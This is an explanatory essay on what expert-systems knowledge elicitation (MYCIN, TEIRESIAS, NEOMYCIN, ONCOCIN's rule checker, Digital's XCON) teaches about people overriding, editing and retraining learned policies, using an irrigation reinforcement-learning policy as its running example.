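# What expert-systems knowledge elicitation teaches about humans editing learned policies

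## Rules, learned policies and ways to correct them

An expert system is a computer program that reaches conclusions in a narrow field, such as infectious disease or computer configuration, by applying rules obtained from human specialists. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s, and large companies adopted them in the 1980s. Getting the rules from specialists was slow and expensive, and so was keeping the rules correct once the program was in use. Most of the AI systems that now play games, steer robots or write software acquired their behaviour through training rather than from specialists' instructions, but people still have to correct them when they go wrong. One way is to express the behaviour in a form that a person can read and change. As in part of the work of building expert systems, someone who knows the task must then say explicitly what the machine should do and in which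 cases.

### Rules and the program that applies them

An if-then rule joins a condition to a conclusion or an action. *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* (Saikai, Peake and Chenu, 2023) uses one to represent common practice among wheat growers around Goondiwindi, Australia: if the soil water the crop can use falls below 99 mm, half of what the soil can hold, then irrigate to 95% of capacity.

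An expert system contains anywhere from a few dozen to many thousands of such rules. The rules and their accompanying facts form its knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the case at hand, often by chaining several rules together. One example of an expert system is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes two ways of chaining rules. Given the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", an engine can start from the fact A and work forward to C. It can also work backward from the question of whether C holds, finding a rule that concludes C, then one that concludes B, and finally asking the user whether A is true.

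Expert systems kept the engine separate from the rules so that people could change the rules without changing the engine. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, explains that MYCIN's designers meant each rule to be a piece of knowledge that people could understand or modify independently of the others. A physician who disagreed with a conclusion could in principle trace it to a rule and fix that rule. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still counts this openness among the great strengths of expert systems. As long as the facts and rules were right and the engine was sound, every conclusion followed by steps that a person could check.

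Building a knowledge base usually took two people, a domain expert and a knowledge engineer. The domain expert is skilled in the task, such as pathology, configuration or flying, and may know nothing about programming. The knowledge engineer questions the expert and writes the rules. Knowledge elicitation is any procedure for making an expert's knowledge explicit, from interviews to the study of worked cases. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, misunderstanding is inherent in this arrangement because the engineer knows far less about the field than the expert does, and the vocabulary experts use with novices is probably too limited for solving hard problems.

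### Behaviour that nobody wrote

A learned policy is a mapping, produced by training, from situations to actions. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the policy may perform very well, although nobody has specified how it should act. Other policies come from imitating recorded demonstrations, and the language models behind today's software agents learn first from large amounts of text.

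Saikai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an irrigation policy for the same wheat crop for which they had written down the growers' rule. Each day the policy takes in nine measurements: the crop's growth stage, its leaf area, the usable water in each of five soil layers, and the total rain and irrigation so far. It returns a probability for each of five amounts of water, from 0 to 40 mm. The reward was the season's profit, calculated as grain revenue minus the cost of water. After training the policy on 20,000 simulated seasons with weather from 1981 to 2010, they tested it on the weather of the following ten years. It earned 2% to 17% more than the conventional rule every year. The tests ran in the same crop simulator as the training, and they expect lower performance in a real field.

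The growers' rule fits in one sentence, but the learned policy consists of 1,448,005 numbers in a neural network, and reading them does not explain its decisions. On two days of one simulated season, the upper two soil layers held almost the same amount of water, yet the policy gave "no irrigation" a probability of 95% on one day and 41% on the other. The crop had grown in between, which may well be a good reason for the difference, but the policy contains no written rule that says so.

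To correct such a policy by hand, a person needs an interpretable interface, meaning a readable form of the model through which people can inspect and change it. Researchers have tried several:

- A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action. Trees extracted from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, as Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, point out.
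- A short program expresses the same kind of tests as code. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned game-playing networks into Python programs to which a person can add a line.
- Named concepts are quantities with ordinary names, such as the position of a ball, from which the model computes its decision. A person can correct a value or remove a concept.
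- Internal features are patterns of activity inside a network to which researchers have attached a meaning. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that struggles with cars on wooden wheels, which an editor repairs by linking the feature "wooden wheels" to "car".
- Written instructions are text that a language-model agent takes in before it starts work. More than 60,000 public software repositories contain a file of this kind, according to a count cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026).

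These forms differ in how they relate to what the computer runs. Kohler and colleagues replace the network with a program, so a person reads the same text that the computer executes. With written instructions and named features, a network still runs, and the readable part may describe it well or badly. Fidelity is how closely the readable form matches what drives the model's behaviour. An edit made through a low-fidelity interface can look right but have a different effect from the one intended.

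### Override, edit and retraining

Saikai and colleagues did not give their policy a weather forecast, though they note that adding one would be simple. The irrigation agents in *Mimir* (2026) do receive a 24-hour forecast. Without a forecast, a policy can prescribe 30 mm of water the day before a storm. Suppose a grower has seen the forecast and wants to prevent this.

The grower can shut the valve for the day. This is an override, which corrects one decision but leaves all 1,448,005 numbers in the model unchanged, so the policy will prescribe the same water the next time the same measurements come up before a storm. The override does change the measurements the policy takes in the next day, because the soil is drier than it would have been.

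The grower can also add a line at the top of the policy: if the forecast predicts more than 10 mm of rain tomorrow, apply no water today. This is an edit, a lasting change to the model's readable form that applies to every future case that meets its conditions. The text of the rest of the policy stays the same, but its behaviour may change, because every skipped irrigation alters the condition of the field the next morning. On some day during flowering, the predicted rain will not come, and the new line will have left the crop short of water at the worst moment. Such a change in behaviour on cases the editor did not have in mind is a side effect. Editing is also limited by the policy's inputs. The nine inputs do not include a forecast, so the grower must add one before the rule can work.

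Retraining changes the policy through new data or new rewards. The grower, or more likely an engineer, adds the forecast as a tenth input and runs the 20,000 seasons again, without writing a rule about rain. The rerun takes less than a day on a desktop computer. Saikai and colleagues expect that with a reliable forecast the policy would learn by itself to hold back water, and that an unreliable one could produce a worse policy than before. The learning procedure stays the same, as does whatever the engineer did not alter in the data and the reward, but any number in the policy may change, including those behind decisions the grower was happy with.

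In practice people combine these. In the robot study reported in *MILE* (2025), users could take over from the robot at any moment, and the researchers then retrained its policy on a handful of these recorded overrides. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell that a new policy is better. An instruction to a language-model agent can leave unclear whether the user wants an override or a lasting change. A user who tells a coding agent to keep a workaround may mean for this task, this project or all future work. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore built a system that first determines whether a correction should persist and then records its scope, conditions and exceptions. It discards instructions that concern only the current task, in effect treating them as overrides.

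### What differs when the behaviour already works

The builders of an expert system started from an empty knowledge base, so the program lacked whatever they failed to obtain from the expert. Someone who edits a learned policy starts from competent behaviour and has to supply only the correction. The irrigation policy, for example, reached at least 96% of the estimated maximum profit in every test year before anyone thought of correcting it. This difference is large enough that it would be a mistake to assume, without checking each one, that the problems of the 1980s also arise with learned policies. The contrast is weaker for an agent's instruction file. People write every line of it, so it resembles a knowledge base more closely than a decision tree extracted from a network does, even though the model that reads it has already learned a great deal.

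Much of experts' skill is tacit knowledge, which a person uses reliably but cannot fully state. King names it as one reason why knowledge engineering was so slow. Training can get around part of the problem. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that tacit knowledge is embedded in what experts do, so a language model can infer it from examples of their decisions. But a person correcting the learned policy still has to put the correction into words, including the exceptions, which experts tend not to mention. For example, a grower who sensibly cancels irrigation before rain may never have asked how much rain is enough, how far to trust the forecast, or at what stage of growth to water anyway.

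An expert may name one cue as the reason for a decision and in fact rely on another. In an expert system this did limited damage, because the program ran on the stated rule, right or wrong, and anyone could look it up. The problem is greater with a learned policy, because the policy may not follow the stated reason either. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers edited language models with a statement of the form "X is Y" or with its denial, "X is not Y". Afterwards the models tended to answer Y in both cases, so the edit had evidently worked through some shortcut rather than through the meaning of the sentence.

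An editor also needs to know what else an edit changes. MYCIN's developers had assumed that an expert could write a new rule without examining the rest, but they had to qualify this. Some experts did better when they saw similar rules, and some needed to understand how the engine would use the new one. *Knowledge Engineering* recounts that the developers came to rely on regression cases, which are stored cases with known right answers, rerun after each edit to reveal side effects. They kept an indexed library of these cases and ran many overnight. Simulators make such checks much easier for learned policies. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) changed the weights of a robot policy that kept dropping a cube short of a bowl, then compared the old and new versions on 128 fresh starts. 81 failures became successes and 2 successes became failures. They also found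 that rerunning an unchanged policy flips about a third of such paired outcomes, so a single regression case proves little about a robot and an editor needs many.

Every rule is valid only within some range. A system is brittle if it fails abruptly on cases its builders did not foresee, with no sign that it has left its range. Training on thousands of varied seasons should make a policy less brittle than a short list of rules, but the irrigation policy was learned from the weather of 1981 to 2010, and Saikai and colleagues warn that climate change may make later years unlike those. The network's output would not reveal the problem. Its last layer turns any nine measurements into five probabilities that add up to one, so a prescription for an unprecedented drought looks like any other. A hand-written rule about rain also has its own range, which the person who wrote it may not have stated.

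Finally, someone has to keep rules or instructions correct after their first use, as errors surface and the world changes. This maintenance took a great deal of labour on XCON, the system Digital Equipment used to configure its computers. Retraining could automate much of this work, but edits made by hand remain, and after each retraining a person must check whether they still help. This is easier when the person knows why each edit was made. A rule in MYCIN could include its author's name and a written justification. The weights of a trained network come with neither, and a line added to a policy has them only if the person who added it wrote them down.

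## Taking rules from physicians and chemists, 1965 to 1983

In the mid-1960s at Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks up a small sample with high-energy electrons and measures the fragments. Chemists use many specialised facts to interpret such data, and DENDRAL's programmers at first wrote these facts into the code. *Knowledge Engineering* gives the example of atomic weights. A function called WEIGHT returned 12 when given C, for carbon, and covered a few other common elements. Memory was scarce, so the programmers included only what they thought the program would need. New test cases repeatedly involved missing elements and isotopes, and each time someone had to change the function.

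The programmers then moved the weights into a lookup list, so they could add an element by adding an entry. But much of what a chemist knows is conditional and does not fit in a list of numbers. The group turned to if-then rules for this knowledge, which Allen Newell had brought into artificial intelligence from work on compilers. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Feigenbaum took up the idea after conversations with Newell, and Don Waterman first tried it on poker. Waterman's success helped persuade the group to recode much of DENDRAL's chemistry as rules.

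Rules made knowledge easier to change, but someone still had to get it from the chemists. *Knowledge Engineering* credits a 1970 paper by Bruce Buchanan and colleagues with observing that putting specialised knowledge into a program was a bottleneck. Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, trace the bottleneck metaphor to a principle Feigenbaum stated in 1977, that a system's performance depends critically on how much knowledge it contains. These accounts are compatible, because if performance depends on knowledge, and an expert and an engineer have to talk through that knowledge to add it, the pace of their conversations limits how good the system can become. The "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" became the standard name for this problem.

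### A MYCIN rule and its explanation

MYCIN began as a plan for a program that would monitor antibiotic prescriptions and warn of inappropriate ones. The group realised that such a monitor would need expert knowledge of antibiotics and data from three separate computers. They avoided the second problem by choosing to build a program that gave advice, with the physician typing in the data. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, wrote it using knowledge from two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline. The physicians found chained rules easier to follow and criticise than the network of linked facts the group had considered first. Shortliffe could quickly show them how the program behaved with the rules they had stated at each meeting.

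Rule 9 reads roughly as follows in English: if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. "Gram-negative" is a result of a staining test that divides most bacteria into two groups. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) defines as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so factors of 0.8 and 0.3 gave 0.86. Experts found these numbers hard to choose, which was the main reason some of them wanted to see similar rules before writing a new one.

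A physician could question MYCIN during a consultation. In a session printed by Scott and colleagues, the program displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY instead of answering. The program's output explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists the facts already established, which are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The rest of the rule follows: if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again displays the next rule up the chain, which uses the category to identify the organism.

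The HOW command works in the opposite direction, tracing a fact back to its origin. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program displays a rule that gave this answer a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2. When the physician asks about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the earlier question. Both commands use a record of every goal the program pursued, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

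### How good the advice was

An earlier trial of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded comparison on meningitis, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The humans could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription.

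Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, judged the results without being told that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a uniform format.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
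|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but only two ratings separated it from the best Stanford specialist. The statistical test found a difference somewhere among the ten prescribers (p < 0.01), and the student's score alone could account for much of that. With ten cases, the study supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it prescribed better. The study tested the finished rules, not how efficiently the group had obtained them. Yu and colleagues left the question of whether physicians would use the program to later work.

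Even the best prescriber satisfied the judges only 65% of the time. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did. The other four added a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. If a specialist from the second group had corrected the program's rules, the first group would have judged its advice worse.

### Letting the expert make the correction

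MYCIN's rules grew through a repeated cycle. The expert told the knowledge engineer what to add or change, the engineer made the changes and reran old cases, the two discussed anything that had gone wrong, and the expert tried new cases until another problem appeared. The project's members considered the time this took one of the key problems in building an expert system. Randall Davis wrote a program, TEIRESIAS, to do much of the engineer's work in this cycle. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session.

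MYCIN has attributed a blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing, and lets TEIRESIAS guide the search for the error. TEIRESIAS starts from the wrong conclusion and displays the rule that produced it, Rule 184. Under this rule, if the organism's category is unknown and it is a gram-negative rod that grows with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert accepts the rule but says its first condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have classified the organism as one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

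TEIRESIAS now displays the two rules that might have reached that category and marks the condition that stopped each one. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that neither applies to this patient. A rule must therefore be missing, and the expert can already tell from the search what it must conclude and that it must apply to this patient. Davis argues that this makes the expert's task much easier, because identifying knowledge the program lacks is easier with the case, the facts and the faulty chain of reasoning on the screen than answering the question "What should I know about the patient?"

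The expert types the new rule in English: if the infection is primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood without a known source elsewhere) and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) for the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interprets text mostly by keywords and turns the two conditions into four, which the expert corrects with a small editor.

Before storing the rule, TEIRESIAS compares it with a rule model, a simple statistical summary of the existing rules on the same topic. The model records which attributes these rules usually mention and which tend to occur together. In this session, it summarises six rules. Those that mention the culture site and the type of infection usually also mention the portal of entry, the route by which the organism entered the body. TEIRESIAS displays this pattern and suggests adding the missing condition. It fills in the gastrointestinal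 tract, because that was the route in this patient, and the expert agrees. The expert declines a second suggestion, to have the rule also infer the organism's identity.

Finally, TEIRESIAS prompts the rule's author for the reason for the change and stores it with the author's name, the date and the case that led to the rule. Ripple-down rules, a later method, made such stored cases part of every correction. TEIRESIAS then reruns the consultation with the saved answers, and all three errors are gone. Now that the category is known, Rule 184 no longer applies, and another rule that needs the category adds *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

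Davis acknowledges several weaknesses. The rule models help only if the existing rules are correct and resemble future ones. Otherwise TEIRESIAS may persist in a mistake, especially since it gives more weight to the model's predictions than to the expert's typed words. The suggested condition may also be too narrow. It limits the new rule to infections that entered through the gut, so if the expert accepts it, the rule works for the current patient but may fail for the next one. The rerun would not reveal this, since it covers only the current patient. Davis writes that he had considered only briefly how a new rule affects the rest of the knowledge base. Finding such side effects required the separate library of regression cases.

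The session is a real run of the program, but it demonstrates the method rather than testing it. Davis created the fault by deleting one rule, so he knew that a single rule would repair it, and he played the expert himself. He reports no figures on how many genuine errors physicians could fix this way, how long they took or how good their rules were. He expected the method to suit the late stages of building a knowledge base, when one or a few rules are missing, but not the early stages, when whole areas are still blank.

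*Knowledge Engineering* calls the experiment highly successful but records that the specialists working with the project never used the complete program routinely. Nwana and colleagues attribute this largely to TEIRESIAS requiring its users to understand how the rules represented knowledge and what the inference engine would do with them. Davis had assumed that a brief explanation would be enough. The experience motivated OPAL, in which cancer specialists described treatments by filling in forms and drawing flowcharts.

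### Checking rules against one another

TEIRESIAS waited for a case to go wrong. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, looked for faults in the rules themselves, before anyone had run a case. Their program examined the knowledge base of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. It searched for four kinds of fault:

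- Two rules are in conflict if they can apply in the same situation but give different results.
- They are redundant if they apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- One rule subsumes another if both give the same result but the second has extra conditions, so that the first applies whenever the second does.
- A rule is missing if some combination of conditions calls for a decision and no rule supplies one.

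The checker first grouped the rules that determined the same quantity in the same context, such as the reduced dose of the drug Cytoxan in one combination of drugs. It then listed every combination of the conditions in those rules. The Cytoxan rules had three conditions, which made eight combinations: whether the blood counts were normal, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. In the printed example, two rules gave the same dose for one combination, two others gave different doses for another, and two combinations had no rule. The checker drafted the conditions of a missing rule and left the dose to the expert.

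An expert had to decide which of these findings were real errors. Some combinations make no sense, such as an infant who is an alcoholic, and an expert may have written overlapping rules on purpose. Redundancy can be harmless for years in a system like ONCOCIN, where the first rule to succeed determines the result, until someone revises one rule without knowing about the other. In a system with certainty factors, redundancy distorts the result immediately, since duplicating a rule with a factor of 0.8 raises belief from 0.8 to 0.96 without any new evidence.

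Suwa and colleagues ran the checker periodically while building ONCOCIN and report that it found rules the cancer expert had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, most of which arose because a rule had the wrong context. Once it proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no quantities should be combined into one quantity with several values. The experts and engineers also found the tables much easier to read than the individual rules. The report gives no counts of errors found or false alarms, so it is evidence that the method was useful on one project but not of how much it caught. The idea spread quickly. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert systems that also looks for unnecessary conditions and rules that chain in a circle.

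A checker of this kind compares rules only with each other, so a table with an entry for every combination and no conflicts can still give the wrong dose in every entry. Someone has to know why each rule is there to judge whether the doses are right.

### Reasons and strategy missing from the rules

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program that taught medical students with MYCIN's rules. Since specialists had supplied the rules and MYCIN could explain its conclusions, he expected to reuse both with little extra work. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982), published as a journal article in 1983, Clancey describes his surprise at how little the explanations could do for a student. One of his examples is Rule 535, which in simplified form has five conditions:

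1. The patient has meningitis.
2. The only evidence about the organism is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The fifth condition contains the medical idea, but the rule does not give the reason for it. Alcoholics are more likely to inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs, and their defences against infection are weaker. A physician who typed WHY when MYCIN asked about drinking would see the rule but not this explanation. MYCIN responded to WHY only by showing which rule needed the answer and what that rule would conclude.

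The order of the other conditions contains a strategy. MYCIN took conditions in order and worked backward from each one before going on to the next, so it had to establish meningitis, and then that the meningitis was bacterial, before asking about alcohol. Some forty similar rules also contained the conditions about meningitis and bacteria. Together they made the program narrow its search step by step, from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to particular bacteria, although nobody had written this plan down. The fourth condition serves a different purpose, which is to keep the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

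Someone reading Rule 535 as plain logic would assume its conditions could go in any order. Moving alcoholism to the top would leave the rule true of exactly the same patients, but MYCIN would ask about drinking before establishing that the patient had meningitis. An editor who knew that age plays no part in the mechanism might delete the fourth condition, and MYCIN would then ask absurd questions about infants. MYCIN also tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, but no author had chosen that order for a medical reason. The text of the knowledge base did not show which kinds of order carried meaning.

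A missing reason also makes it hard to see where a rule stops being valid. Another MYCIN rule is not to give tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician who knows this can set the rule aside when the infection threatens the child's life, because stained teeth are the lesser harm. An editor who knows it can check when the permanent teeth finish forming before changing the age limit, which can't be judged from the rule alone. Clancey makes the same point about a rule with a table that converts the protein level in spinal fluid into 18 certainty factors across five ranges. A physician new to MYCIN would need to know why the table was correct before changing any of it.

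When Clancey asked physicians why a rule they believed and followed was right, they often could not explain, or answered slowly and tentatively. Psychologists were studying this difficulty in experiments at about the same time.

### NEOMYCIN

Davis had already given MYCIN meta-rules, his term for rules about the use of other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule made the program try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning gram-positive rods. Clancey objected that this still mixed medicine with strategy. The meta-rule relied on a general principle, to consider common causes first, and on the medical fact that Enterobacteriaceae commonly cause pelvic infections. Writing a separate meta-rule for every infection would repeat the principle many times without stating it.

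NEOMYCIN, the system Clancey built from MYCIN's knowledge, stores medical knowledge separately from diagnostic strategy. The medical part arranges diseases in a hierarchy and labels the relations between them. For example, it lists gram-negative rods under bacterial meningitis as an unusual cause. The strategic part consists of meta-rules that mention no disease, such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them", which comes after the corresponding rule for common causes. When the program is considering bacterial meningitis, this meta-rule looks up whatever is labeled "unusual cause" and adds it to the list of possibilities. A physician can then add another unusual cause by adding a medical fact, without having to place it correctly among the conditions of dozens of rules, and an engineer can change the strategy once for all diseases.

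The conversion took Clancey many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, working out what the conditions were for. A project could not have done this if those people had left. NEOMYCIN made the order of reasoning explicit, but some strategy remained implicit in the order of certain meta-rules, which nothing in the system explained. It also did not store the medical justifications, so, like MYCIN, it could not explain how alcoholism leads to meningitis. Clancey based his case on a close reading of the rules and the work of taking them apart. He did not compare the mistakes people make when they edit rules with and without the reasons, so the claim that reasons make edits safer is well argued but untested.

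Ten years after the article appeared, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, still defended the separation but no longer saw justifications as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He now thought they should record what had been wrong with the previous version, given how people were using it, because a system's goals and the meanings of its terms change over time. In MYCIN, for example, "significant" had come to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination.

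The reason stored in Davis's session is of this second kind. It records that the system had failed to determine the organism's category, which let Rule 184 misidentify the organism. A later editor could learn from it which error the new rule was meant to fix, but not why a blood infection that began in the gut points to Enterobacteriaceae.

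## XCON at Digital Equipment, 1978 to 1989: the cost of keeping rules current

Digital Equipment Corporation had to keep the rules of a program called R1 correct through years of daily use, which nobody had to do for MYCIN because it stayed in the research laboratory. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began R1 for the company in December 1978. Digital, which called the program XCON, began using it in its factories in January 1980 and was still changing its rules seven years later. The people involved recorded the number of rules, who maintained them and what went wrong.

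### From an order to a buildable computer

Most computer makers sold standard systems with a few options, but Digital let customers choose the components, so most of its systems were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components, and orders often lacked a part that another part needed or combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew the diagrams technicians used to assemble the machine. Digital had tried several times to automate this work with conventional programs. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott attributes the failures to the amount of specialised knowledge the task required.

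R1 started with one model, the VAX-11/780, for which Digital supported about 420 components. A configurer needed to know roughly eight properties of each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could control, which came to more than 3,300 facts. The configurer also had to know which parts could go together and where. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives the example of placing unibus modules, the circuit boards that sit on one of the machine's data channels. The boards plug into backplanes, which have four or nine slots, and the backplanes go into a box with room for five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones. However, the first of the box's two power regulators supplies only the first two positions, and all the boards in a backplane must draw power from the same regulator, so a nine-slot backplane cannot take the second and third positions.

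The boards also have a best sequence, which depends on their interrupt priority and transfer rate. When the next board does not fit in the remaining slots, the configurer can leave those slots empty or put in a later board first. If the box is too full to leave slots empty and changing the sequence would impair the machine, the configurer has to add another box to the customer's order, and possibly a cabinet to hold it.

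### Matching rules to a half-built machine

Unlike MYCIN, which worked backward from a question, R1 worked forward from the order. Its working memory held descriptions of the components, the parts of the machine it had already put together and the current subtask. In each cycle, the inference engine compared all the rules with working memory, chose one whose conditions held and carried out its action. The action changed working memory, so different rules matched in the next cycle. An order typically took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each step.

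One rule from the first version has the name PUT-UB-MODULE-6. It applies if all of the following hold:

- R1 is currently putting unibus modules into backplanes and has chosen the next module.
- The module is a multiplexer terminal interface and has no panel space yet.
- R1 has established how many slots the module needs and of what type, and a suitable backplane has that many free.
- R1 has also established the backplane's position in the box and the current load on it.

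The action is to start another subtask, which checks whether the cabinet has panel space for a multiplexer. That subtask has its own rules.

McDermott had expected to need some rules to propose arrangements and others to reject them. But R1 could identify a correct next step each time and never had to remove a component it had placed. This made knowledge easy to add, because a new rule specified the situations in which it applied and would normally take effect in all of them.

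R1 relied heavily on one feature of its rule language, OPS. When two rules matched and one matched everything the other did and more, OPS chose the more specific one. So an engineer could add an exception without touching the general rule, by writing a second rule with an extra condition. But nothing in the text of the general rule showed that the exception existed. A later editor who changed the general rule, expecting to change R1's behaviour everywhere, would have had to find the exceptions some other way.

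### What the experts left out

Dick Caruso, a Digital engineer, had already divided the configuration task into subtasks. McDermott learned the basics from him in a few days, took home two manuals and wrote a prototype of R1, with about 250 rules, in three person-months. By April 1979 it could configure simple orders correctly. Judging by its mistakes on more complex ones, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, and Digital received a commitment that R1 would get at least 75% of orders right by the end of September. He met the deadline, by which time R1 had about 750 rules. Handling special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task, even before R1 was in regular use.

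McDermott obtained these rules by running orders through R1 and showing the resulting diagrams to configuration experts. When an expert found a fault, he and the expert discussed in which situations R1's action was wrong and what it should have done. These discussions started from a wrong result, as TEIRESIAS had. One fault usually led to several new rules. One corrected the fault, and the others covered situations that the expert associated with it but that had not come up before.

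Much of this knowledge was not written down. When asked to describe their work, the experts listed their subtasks in order, and McDermott found this account sparse but highly reliable. They also knew a great deal about when a particular part could go in a particular place. He came to believe that they could supply this detail only when they saw R1 make a mistake and recognized what it lacked. His evidence is his own experience on one project. He did not test other ways of questioning the same experts, so a better interviewer might have learned more before the mistakes occurred.

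For two of the subtasks, the experts swore that they had told him everything relevant. He took them at their word and wrote these parts as fixed procedures in the programming language LISP, which seemed appropriate for complete knowledge. The procedures were later replaced by about 25 rules because the knowledge turned out to be incomplete, so the experts' confidence was evidently a poor reason to stop asking.

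### Fifty orders and eight months in the factory

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts examined the results in groups of ten, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. After each group, McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer corrected the component descriptions, and R1 configured the faulty orders again. The experts found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers worked out. They thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses, and Digital's staff expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly before long.

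From May to December 1980, factory staff sent in problem reports on about 40% of the orders. An engineer, Vaidis Mongirdas, looked into each report and found five causes, all about equally common:

- The description of a component was wrong.
- A rule was wrong.
- A rule was missing.
- The order data entered into R1 contained an error.
- The configuration was correct, and the person reporting it was confused.

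R1's error rate was therefore well below 40%. If each cause accounted for a fifth of the reports and each report concerned one order, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders and wrong descriptions another 8%. The total, 24%, is the same as the highest error rate consistent with the test results (12 faulty orders out of 50). This rough calculation suggests that R1 did no worse in the factory than in the test. Digital's staff were disappointed because they had expected few mistakes to remain once the twelve found in the test were fixed.

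Those repairs covered only situations that the 50 orders contained. A combination of parts that occurs in one order in a hundred has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 50, and Digital's catalogue allowed a vast number of rare combinations. McDermott gives the same explanation, that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The orders were also changing. By June 1980 the average order had significantly more components than at the time of the test, and R1 needed four minutes of computing time for it instead of two and a half.

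The test had another gap, because the experts judged whether the configurations were correct rather than whether a factory could use them. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that R1 added missing components to incomplete orders. The complaint came as a shock because Digital had wanted the program largely for that purpose. But when a plant received an incomplete order, which happened about a fifth of the time, it assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest. It could not build from a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. McDermott and two colleagues changed R1 to configure such orders a second time, leaving out any component that lacked something it needed. The change took less than a person-month and about 50 rules.

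### Easy to extend, hard to read

In the first half of 1980, while Digital was deciding who should look after R1, McDermott and three others at Carnegie Mellon rewrote it in OPS5, a new version of the rule language. Translating the rules would have taken a few weeks, but they spent four person-months on a thorough rewrite because R1 had been given so much knowledge that its original design had not allowed for. Some rules were redundant, and in places many rules did what one general rule could have done, or did something simple in a complicated way.

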